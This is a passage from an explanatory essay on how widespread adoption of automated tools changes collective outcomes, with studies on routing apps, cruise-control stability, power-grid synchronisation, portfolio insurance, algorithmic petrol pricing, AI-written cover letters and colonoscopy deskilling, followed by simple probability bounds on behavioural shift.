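The guarantee covers only the drivers who gain the information, and others may still be worse off. A network that fails the test would produce the paradox under some travel times, but not necessarily under a city's actual ones. Acemoglu and colleagues note that few real road networks pass, so a planner can rarely rule out the paradox by looking at a map. A less strict condition is enough when only one group lacks complete knowledge and the app gives that group all of it. The paradox is then impossible in any network where no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. The town's network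 meets this condition, but the special case doesn't apply because the app showed the larger group only road A and left both groups with gaps in their knowledge.

### When traffic swings back and forth

The examples so far assume that traffic settles down, but it may not if app users react to out-of-date information or react too strongly. Take two identical roads and an app that sends all its users to whichever road was faster at the last update, while everyone else splits evenly. If a share $a$ of drivers uses the app, the favoured road carries $(1 + a)/2$ of the traffic and becomes the slower one, so all the app's users switch roads at the next update.

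The traffic split between the two roads alternates between 55–45 and 45–55 at 10 percent adoption, and between 90–10 and 10–90 at 80 percent. If each road flows freely with up to 60 percent of the traffic, the roads start to jam in turn once adoption passes 20 percent. An hourly traffic count would not show the problem, because each road carries half the cars on average.

*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) analyses a fuller model of two routes with delayed information. It identifies two ways to prevent the jams that the delay causes, which are to report travel times averaged over a long enough period or to have fewer vehicles follow the recommendations. The second remedy implies that an app could work well at first but fail when it gains more users.

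Swings can occur even if the information is current. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who can change route at every junction. The fraction of drivers choosing a road grows in proportion to how much faster that road is than the average alternative:

$$\dot{r}_m = r_m\,(\bar{\pi} - \pi_m),$$

where $r_m$ is the fraction choosing road $m$, $\pi_m$ is the remaining travel time by that road, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average over the alternatives. The fraction keeps growing for as long as the road is even slightly faster. Cars take time to fill a road, so by the time the two travel times are equal, too many drivers are already heading the same way.

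The model has a balance point at which the network can carry as much traffic as its narrowest set of roads allows, but a disturbed network may not return to it. Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that traffic on two parallel highways can oscillate indefinitely. They propose limiting how fast drivers respond, for instance by changing how often apps update their suggestions.

Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, derive a condition under which traffic on parallel roads returns to balance after a small disturbance:

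$$\ell < \frac{2\mu}{\lambda\eta}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the most that the information shown to drivers can change when a road gets slightly fuller, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which cars arrive. $\mu$ measures how much the flow of cars out of a road increases as it fills, and $\eta$ measures how strongly drivers respond to the information. If drivers become twice as responsive, the information has to vary half as sharply with traffic for the guarantee to hold. The model treats all drivers alike, but wider adoption would presumably raise the average response, so a guarantee that holds when few drivers use a display may fail when many do. Traffic might still be stable in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

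Toso and colleagues, by contrast, prove that traffic always settles down in their two-route model, where the split of drivers depends only on current travel times, with no delay or momentum. The disagreement over whether apps destabilise traffic is therefore mainly about how drivers respond, which researchers could measure. All these results come from models, so they show that swings can occur but not how often they do.

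### Cruise control and string stability

Adaptive cruise control automatically adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap from the car in front. If the first car in a line slows briefly, every car behind it has to respond. The line is string stable if the change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. In an unstable line, light braking at the front can become a near stop further back, causing a "phantom" traffic jam without any accident or bottleneck.

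A common model of such a car gives its acceleration as

$$\dot{v} = k_1(s - s_0 - Tv) + k_2(v_{\text{lead}} - v),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car in front, $s$ is the gap between them and $s_0$ is the gap when both are standing still. $T$ is the desired time gap in seconds. The numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) use a stability condition that, for this model, simplifies to

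$$\tfrac{1}{2}k_1T^2 + k_2T > 1.$$

They simulate a line of cars with $k_1 = k_2 = 0.5$. At a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left side is about 0.5 and the line is unstable. At 3.2 seconds, it is about 4.2 and each car responds more smoothly than the one ahead. But the longer gap reduces road capacity to at most 1,125 vehicles an hour per lane, before allowing for the length of the cars. A driver choosing a following distance has little reason to think about its effect on stability or capacity.

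*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. A lead car drove set patterns of speed changes while the test car followed with its cruise control on. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a version of the model above, with a sensor delay added, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the simple condition, which ignores the delay, is between about 0.15 and 0.45, well short of 1.

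They then drove seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 miles per hour, all with cruise control at the shortest setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 miles per hour. Its speed fell below 25 miles per hour, the minimum for its cruise control, so the system returned control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a less severe slowdown, with the last car's system staying on.

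If the disturbance grew by the same factor at each car, that factor was about 1.23. A single car with cruise control would then have turned a 6 mph slowdown into one of about 7.4 mph, an increase its driver might not notice. The large effect needs several such cars in a row. If cars are in random order, the chance that seven given cars in a row all have cruise control on is $a^7$. That is less than 1 percent when half of drivers use it and 48 percent when nine in ten do. So a test with one car, or a trial on a road where few people have the system, would rarely produce the large effect.

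The cars in these tests are now eight years old, and the tests don't show that cruise control made traffic worse, because human drivers also cause phantom jams and Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with them to later work. Gunter and colleagues also cite a ring-track experiment in which one autonomous car, programmed to smooth traffic, eliminated stop-and-go waves. The effect of adoption depends on whether the system amplifies or dampens disturbances in traffic, which most buyers can't tell before they buy.

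### Road capacity as the automated share rises

Recent simulations suggest that as automated cars replace human drivers, much of the gain in road capacity could come late in the transition. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained a driving program by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and mixed it with simulated human drivers.

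| Automated share | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Gain over human traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | none |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.5% |

Raising the share of automated cars from 0% to 50% adds 18 vehicles an hour, and raising it from 75% to 100% adds 84. A straight-line projection from the first half of the trend would give a gain of 36 at full adoption instead of 120. Kumar and colleagues attribute the slow start to the remaining human drivers, whose uneven driving limits what the automated cars can do.

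Following distance affects road capacity more than the share of cars that are automated. In a separate set of simulations with only automated cars, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60 percent kept a one-second gap and 1,508 when 60 percent kept a two-second gap, with the remaining cars divided between the other settings. That difference of 265 is more than double the gain from replacing every human driver with automation. If owners can choose the gap, as they could in the 2018 cars, the number of automated cars would not be enough to predict capacity.

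Automation lowers the flow of traffic in some conditions. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) simulated drivers based on recorded movements of both automated and human-driven cars. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), the automated cars left longer time gaps than people did, so adding more of them reduced the road's capacity. At 20 and 30 metres per second they left shorter gaps, and adding more of them raised capacity. However, once traffic became too dense and slowed down, a road with only automated cars carried the least traffic, so the extra capacity was missing when it would have been most useful.

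Lyu and colleagues also simulated how disturbances spread through lines of 100 vehicles. In the worst mixes at 10 metres per second, with many automated cars bunched together, a disturbance could grow to about 3.5 times its original size by the end of the line, an average increase of about 1.3 percent per car. In the worst mixes at 20 metres per second, it could grow to about 1.4 times its original size, and at 30 to less than 1.05 times. The disturbances that grew had cycles of roughly a minute or longer, so a short test with a few cars could easily miss them. High adoption with bunching raised the maximum flow at the higher speeds but made flow drop more sharply once traffic exceeded that maximum.

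The order of the cars matters as well as their number. A lane reserved for automated vehicles would group them together and could strengthen their effect on traffic disturbances, whether good or bad. A controller trained for several adoption shares would therefore still need to handle different orderings and speeds.

The 2026 studies differ partly because Kumar's program was trained to drive efficiently, while Lyu's automated cars imitate vehicles already on the road. Lyu and colleagues note that studies often report larger benefits when they assume cars can communicate and coordinate. They also warn that some of their own high-speed results may reflect the highways where the automated cars' data was collected rather than the cars themselves. Both studies leave out lane changes. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed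 Automated and Human Traffic* that the simple rules common traffic simulators use for other vehicles don't reproduce the full variety of human driving.

### Ten thousand heaters

Power grids rely on people not doing things at the same time. Suppose a town has 10,000 electric heaters, each of which is on 20 percent of the time. If they switch on and off independently, the average number running is 2,000, and the standard deviation is

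$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 40.$$

The number of heaters running will almost always be between 1,880 and 2,120, which is within three standard deviations of the mean. An engineer can plan for 2,200 and expect to be safe, although all 10,000 could in principle run at once.

Now suppose the owners install a controller that runs each heater when electricity is cheapest. If all the controllers follow the same price schedule, they can switch on all 10,000 heaters at once, which would raise peak demand to five times the old average. Each heater may still run for 20 percent of the day and use the same amount of energy, so monthly bills and meter readings would look normal.

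The problem appears well before everyone has a controller. With a share $a$ of heaters on the schedule and the rest independent, the expected number running at the scheduled time is

$$10{,}000a + 2{,}000(1 - a) = 2{,}000 + 8{,}000a.$$

At 5 percent adoption this is 2,400, which is already ten of the original standard deviations above the old average and more than the engineer planned for.

Perfect synchronisation isn't necessary either. If each pair of heaters has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number running becomes

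$$40\sqrt{1 + 9{,}999\rho}.$$

A correlation of just 0.01 between heaters increases the town's swings from about 40 to about 400, though so weak a link would be hard to detect by comparing two heaters. Randomised delays, which utilities can also use for car charging, work by breaking this link.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

In Germany, the common signal was the grid's frequency. European grids run at 50 hertz, or cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations and solar panels supply more than people use, and falls when they supply less. Under an old connection rule, small generators on Germany's low-voltage network had to disconnect when the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. When solar panels were rare, losing them all at once made little difference.

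Households, farms and businesses in Germany bought many solar panels, encouraged by guaranteed payments for their electricity. By the end of 2011 the country had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, most of it on the low-voltage network. The whole synchronised grid of continental Europe had 3 gigawatts of fast-acting reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two of the largest power-station units.

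On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could have pushed the frequency past 50.2 hertz and made the inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, all shut down together, as the old rule required. If 10 gigawatts of panels had been running under that rule, their shutdown would have turned the surplus into a shortage more than three times as large as the reserve. The frequency would then have fallen, possibly far enough for automatic equipment to start cutting off customers.

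The frequency does sometimes go that high. On 4 November 2006, the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part reached about 51.4 hertz. Solar panels were producing nothing because it was around ten in the evening, and Germany had far fewer of them at the time.

Regulators changed the requirements for both new and existing equipment. From 2012, new inverters on the low-voltage network had to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 hertz, by 40 percent for each additional hertz, and disconnect only at 51.5. At 50.45 hertz, for example, an inverter cuts its output by 10 percent instead of shutting off. In July 2012, the German government's System Stability Ordinance ordered a retrofit of roughly 315,000 older solar installations larger than 10 kilowatts, in stages up to the end of 2014. Technicians had to change settings or software on equipment that people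 already owned, one site at a time, because the original rule had suited a much smaller number of panels.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Equipment that uses power can cause a similar problem. Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips by switching to batteries and generators. One data centre doing this has little effect on the grid, but a cluster of them can remove a large amount of demand within seconds.

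In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt power line in Virginia, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect, caused six voltage dips in less than a minute and a half, according to a January 2025 review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup supplies. The grid operators had not disconnected the data centres and had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

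This happened partly because of how the backup systems counted dips. Some allowed a few brief dips, but if three came within a minute, they moved the data centre to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. This setting is sensible for a single building whose owner wants to avoid repeated switching, but when many neighbouring buildings use it, the third dip on a shared line makes them all leave the grid.

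The grid in Virginia suddenly had too much power, rather than the sudden shortage that was the danger in the German case. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The incident caused no blackout, but a larger cluster of data centres with the same settings would cause a larger rise. To estimate its size, a grid operator needs to know which data centres share a protection setting as well as how much power they use.

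## How does adoption change markets, hiring and human skill?

The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time because they shared a setting that suited each of them individually. American pension funds had a similar problem in October 1987. Many had adopted the same rule for selling shares, and it worked only if someone else was willing to buy.

### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

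A fund that owns shares can protect itself by buying a put option, a contract that lets it sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. In the 1980s the firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein and its imitators sold a cheaper substitute called portfolio insurance. The fund used a model to decide how many shares to sell when the market fell and buy back when it rose, so that it would own few shares by the time a fall became severe. Funds mostly sold stock-index futures instead, contracts whose value follows a whole index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks.

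stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account by a member of the official inquiry, explains how the strategy could save money. Selling low and buying high loses a little each time, but the losses were supposed to add up to less than the price of a put. They would do so if prices moved less than the sellers of puts feared, and if the fund could always trade close to the current price. The second assumption was reasonable for a single fund, whose sales were tiny beside the rest of the market.

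By October 1987, funds were insuring $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the Brady Commission, found that a fund following a typical model would sell at least 20 percent of its shares after a 10 percent fall in the market. The market fell by about that much between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under the models, funds should therefore have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders could guess that the rest was coming, and some sold first.

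On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion, more than 40 percent of that day's futures trading excluding market makers. They also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly, and one insurer sold thirteen batches of just under $100 million each. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange.

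The danger of such a rule depends on how many funds use it. Let $a$ be the insured fraction of the market, and suppose insured funds sell 2 percent of their shares for every 1 percent that prices fall, roughly as the Commission described. Let $\lambda$ be the percentage by which prices drop when investors sell 1 percent of all shares. An initial fall of $d$ percent then triggers sales that lower prices by a further $2\lambda a d$ percent, which triggers more sales, and so on. The total fall is

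$$d\left(1 + 2\lambda a + (2\lambda a)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{d}{1 - 2\lambda a}, \qquad \text{if } 2\lambda a < 1.$$

American shares were worth roughly $3 trillion, so $a$ was between 2 and 3 percent. With $a = 0.025$ and $\lambda = 5$, an initial fall of 6 percent becomes a total fall of 8 percent. If buyers grow scarce and $\lambda$ rises to 15, the total is 24 percent, and at $\lambda = 20$ the series grows without limit. When only 0.1 percent of the market was insured, the same initial fall would have become 6.2 percent even with $\lambda$ at 15. The first funds to use portfolio insurance could not have learned from their own results what would happen once many others used it.

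The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the case against portfolio insurance. Insurers sold about $6 billion on the Monday, or roughly 0.2 percent of the market. For those sales alone to explain the whole fall, $\lambda$ would have to be around 100. The Commission's account therefore also depends on other traders having sold because they expected the insurers to sell, and on the absence of people who might normally have bought shares after such a fall.

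The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that account. It objected that the "cascade theory", in which insurers' futures sales and arbitrageurs' share sales trigger each other and push prices down, relied on assumptions that might not match how people actually traded. In its view, the theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, caused by a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth. *Final Report* (1988), from an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, attributed some of the gap between the two markets to trading delays and late price reports in New York. The exchange had a stake in the question because the insurers traded its futures.

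In 1987, share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone had portfolio insurance, and the Dow had lost about 23 percent in two days in October 1929. A crash could therefore happen without portfolio insurance, and how much it added to the 1987 crash is still disputed. The product more clearly failed the funds that bought it. It promised to protect them by selling in time, but by Monday morning they were already about $8 billion behind on the sales their models required. Regulators later introduced trading halts, partly to allow time for people willing to buy shares to appear.

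### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Selling in a falling market hurts the other sellers, but petrol stations that adopt the same kind of pricing software may all gain at drivers' expense.

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so a station can follow its rivals' prices minute by minute. Harrington (2024) describes petrol pricing as a natural opportunity for an outside software firm, because stations may change prices several times a day and a better pricing rule can be worth a lot. Many German stations adopted software from one such firm, a2i Systems. Vendors describe programs that learn from past prices, sales and costs, then set prices to maximise profit, usually without a person approving each change.

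Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what the software did to margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs. They first had to work out who was using it, since no public record lists the stations that bought it or the dates. Two of the four authors describe the method in a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team looked for sudden changes in four habits of each station:

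- how many times a day it changed its prices
- how fast it responded to a competitor's price change
- how strongly its prices followed the cost of crude oil
- how strongly they followed local weather.

For each habit, they found the week with the strongest evidence of a lasting change. A single change could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four habits changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test. Most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors' publicity suggests the software became widely available in Germany. This timing is some evidence that the method detected adoption of the software rather than something else.

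Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations whose margins were about to rise anyway might have been keener to buy the software. The team therefore used the decisions of the big fuel brands. When a brand's headquarters supports a new technology, its stations become more likely to adopt it, for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The team could not observe headquarters' decisions directly, so it estimated them from the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. Using only the differences in adoption that this share predicts, the team found that the software raised margins by about 15 percent, or a little over 1 cent on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

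The paper's main result is that the effect depended on a station's local competitors. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Where all had adopted, Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose almost 40 percent compared with similar markets where no station had.

A made-up example shows why one adopter may not be enough. Two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500. If one cuts its price by a cent, it wins all the customers and earns €900 a day until the other matches the cut. Each then earns €450 a day. If the other station takes six hours to react, the price-cutter earns an extra €100, enough to make up for two days at the lower margin. If the other station has software that reacts in five minutes, the extra is €1.39, enough to make up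 for 40 minutes.

So if both stations have fast software, neither has much reason to cut its price. If only one has it, that station can still profit by undercutting its slower neighbour, and competition continues. The German price data fit this explanation. Clark and Ershov report that where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

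An early evaluation would probably have missed the effect. If stations adopted the software independently of each other, both stations would have it in only 4 percent of two-station markets when national adoption was 20 percent, and in 64 percent when national adoption was 80 percent.

The study's weakest point is that it never observes adoption directly. If a brand had changed its whole pricing policy in the summer of 2017, all its stations might have changed several habits at once and earned higher margins, even without new software. The study could then have mistaken the policy change for adoption. Using brand-level adoption would not remove this error, because the policy would affect the brand's stations together. But neighbouring stations usually belong to different brands, and one brand's new policy would not easily explain why margins rose only where every neighbour had changed as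 well.

It is also unclear whether the programs learned to collude. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that fast automated pricing can keep prices high without the rewards and punishments that economists associate with collusion. In their model, even one firm with better technology can raise prices for everybody. The German results give little support to that one-firm case, since margins did not rise when only some stations adopted, but they are compatible with a version of the model in which all the firms have fast software.

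The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same vendor. If they did, a single program might be setting both prices, perhaps using both stations' data. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software, because the answer matters for any law on pricing algorithms.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers can lose useful information even when nobody coordinates. On the short-term online job site Freelancer.com, applicants send a price and a brief letter. Before ChatGPT, a letter that addressed a job's details was a good sign, partly because it took time to write. Economists call this a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. It is informative as long as people who would do the job well find it easier or more worthwhile to send than people who wouldn't.

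To see what cheap writing does to such a signal, suppose that half of all applicants are capable and write tailored letters, while the other half don't bother. An employer who receives a tailored letter can be sure that its writer is capable. Now let a share $a$ of the less capable applicants use AI to tailor theirs. The chance that the writer of a tailored letter is capable becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5a} = \frac{1}{1 + a}.$$

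This is 83 percent at $a = 0.2$ and 50 percent at $a = 1$, which is no better than picking an applicant at random. Capable people who still write their letters alone lose just as much of the employer's trust, because the employer can't tell the letters apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether something like this had happened. They used the site's records of 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024, including the text of the letters and the time each applicant opened the job post. A language model scored a large sample of letters from 0 to 18 on questions such as whether the writer had understood the task. Tailoring counted for more than general polish, and a letter nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying,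 which averaged just under a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a much better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of letter score | 1.7 points | about 0 |

Here, a "much better letter" means one that is a standard deviation better than another. The average bid was around $149. The later figures, except the number of applications, come from spring and summer 2024.

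Before ChatGPT, the same applicant's letters scored higher when they took longer to write, and applicants who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Time spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the letters which applicants were careful.

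Only 1,659 hires in the later data have letters that can be compared with results, against 8,185 in the earlier data. The uncertainty is still too small to explain the change. In the later data, an extra point changes the chance of a five-star result by between about −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points, well below the earlier 1.7.

A harder objection is that much else changed at the same time. The number of applications per job more than doubled, and the share from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 12.5 to 20.7 percent. An employer with 63 letters to read may give each one less attention, which would weaken the link between letters and hiring even if the letters were as informative as before. ChatGPT may also have changed which coding jobs people outsource. Still, the timing points to AI writing, since the hiring advantage of a better letter began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's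 release and shrank again after the site added its own tool. The extra applications may also have come because letters became easier to write, which would make them part of the same shift.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers in the simulation hire the most capable fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least capable fifth 14 percent more often. This is partly because the better workers in this market tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers have to compare workers mainly on price. Wages fall by 5 percent, while employers end up about as well off as before because cheaper labour makes up for weaker hires. These results come from a model fitted to the old market. The real change was probably smaller, since employers in 2024 were still willing to pay more for a worker with a good letter.

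Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 51 percent after an AI writing tool became available. Its data come from the same website, so it is stronger evidence that the measurement is right than that other labour markets behave the same way.

Experiments can hold other conditions fixed, and their results are more mixed. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), employers and investors were 4 to 9 percent less accurate at judging applicants and startup founders who had been given access to ChatGPT. But accuracy improved for people from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because weak English had been hiding their expertise. In the *Labor market signals* (2026) experiments, AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared little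 about, so it didn't win them more interviews. After learning that applicants were using AI, recruiters placed more value on a good letter written by a person. An employer who can identify such letters may therefore recover part of the lost information, although the website's employers had no direct way to identify them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A tool may also change the skill of the people who use it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Doctors who get used to the marks might search less carefully when the system is off.

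Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors had less choice than most adopters. This helps the study because they couldn't save the AI for difficult patients. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

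In the three months before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In roughly the three months afterwards, the figure on days without AI was 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

After adoption, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days with AI, 2.9 points more than on days without it. That comparison alone would suggest that AI raised detection. Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before adoption, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors' unaided performance had declined, the trial's comparison group no longer represented ordinary care without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier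 trials.

The low figure on AI days is also a reason to doubt the skill-loss explanation. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the AI worked that well in Poland and the patients were alike, detection with AI should have been well above 22.4 percent, and perhaps above the original 28.4. One possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Their median age was three years lower, and age was the strongest predictor of an adenoma. The study's adjustment for age used only two groups, under 60 and over.

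Poland had also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to treat people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A change in the kinds of patients or hurrying by doctors could have lowered detection. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they couldn't check whether doctors had hurried. The counts of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were nearly identical in the two periods.

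In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the national register records this without waiting for laboratory results.

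| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last column combines results from Polish doctors, who were switching between days with AI and days without it, and Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less carefully during a period of regular AI use and recover once it ends. If so, both results could be right, and an occasional system failure would be riskier for a hospital than a planned return to working without AI.

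The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill, either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and by then the group had had well over a year of extra practice. A count of larger polyps would also miss a decline that affected only small ones.

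There is little other evidence. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised trial in which doctors alternate between longer periods with and without AI. Such a trial would better separate AI's effect on skill from unrelated changes.

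### What the four cases share and where they differ

Before each tool arrived, people were supplying something useful without being asked. Once enough of them changed their behaviour, that supply shrank or disappeared.

| Case | What people could count on before | What adoption changed | Adoption needed for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance | Buyers when a fund needed to sell | Many funds sold at once | 2–3% of the market's value |
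| Petrol pricing | Neighbours who were slow to match a price cut | Every neighbour matched it at once | All stations in a small local market |
| Cover letters | A tailored letter took time and care | Anyone could produce one in seconds | Unknown |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors searched carefully without AI | They may have searched less carefully | One doctor |

The last column makes it hard to name a safe level of adoption. A few percent of the market may have been enough to worsen a crash, whereas software did little for a petrol station's margins if either of its two neighbours had none. For cover letters, Galdin and Silbert could track only the site's own AI tool, which applicants used for 14 percent of later applications, and not how many people pasted in text from ChatGPT. For colonoscopy, the adoption share hardly matters because a doctor's habits depend on their own use of AI, not on how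 many colleagues have it.

The cases also differ in who is harmed. Insured funds lost money because of one another's sales, which gave them a reason to abandon the strategy, and many did. Petrol stations have no such reason, because they bought the software to raise their margins. An applicant who gives up AI while everyone else keeps it would spend more time on each letter and still face a sceptical employer. A hospital could, at least in principle, restore its doctors' skills by having them regularly work without AI, even if no other hospital did the same.

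## Why is the shift hard to bound in advance?

No single adoption share is safe for every system, but a short proof gives a more general guarantee that limits how much operating conditions can change when adoption rises by a given amount. This guarantee covers one person at a time and assumes that adoption doesn't change how anyone behaves.

### A bound for one person

Let $H$ be the probability distribution of a non-adopter's behaviour and $M$ that of an adopter's. If a share $a$ of people have adopted, the behaviour of a person picked at random follows the mixture

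$$P_a = (1-a)H + aM.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose adoption goes from $a_0$ to $a$ while $H$ and $M$ stay the same. For any event $B$, such as "this driver leaves a gap of less than one second",

$$P_a(B) - P_{a_0}(B) = (a - a_0)\,\bigl(M(B) - H(B)\bigr).$$

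The last factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_a, P_{a_0}) \le |a - a_0|.$$

If adoption rises from 5 to 30 percent, the distance between the distributions of behaviour before and after is at most 0.25. So if 10 percent of drivers left short gaps before, at most 35 percent will do so afterwards. The shift reaches 0.25 only if adopters never do what non-adopters do. If the two groups' behaviour differs by 0.2, the shift is 0.05.

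This limit is of little use for rare dangers. A dangerous manoeuvre that one driver in a million makes could become one that a quarter of drivers make without breaking it. A limit on the ratio of the two probabilities works better. When adoption rises,

$$\frac{P_a(B)}{P_{a_0}(B)} \le \frac{a}{a_0},$$

because the part of the risk that comes from adopters grows in proportion to their number and the rest shrinks. Going from 5 to 30 percent can therefore multiply the risk by six at most, from one in a million to six in a million. But if nobody had adopted at the time of the tests, $a_0$ is zero and the ratio has no limit.

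### A hundred people at once

Junctions, markets and power grids respond to many people together. Suppose automated behaviour is wholly new, and each of 100 agents adopts it independently with probability 5 percent. Before release, the chance that at least one of them behaves in the new way was zero. Afterwards it is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994,$$

and this is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the whole group's behaviour. For a single agent it is 0.05.

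Total variation also measures how easily an observer could tell two sets of conditions apart. If both are equally likely, the best possible guess is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. An observer would guess right 52.5 percent of the time after watching one agent and 99.7 percent of the time after watching all 100.

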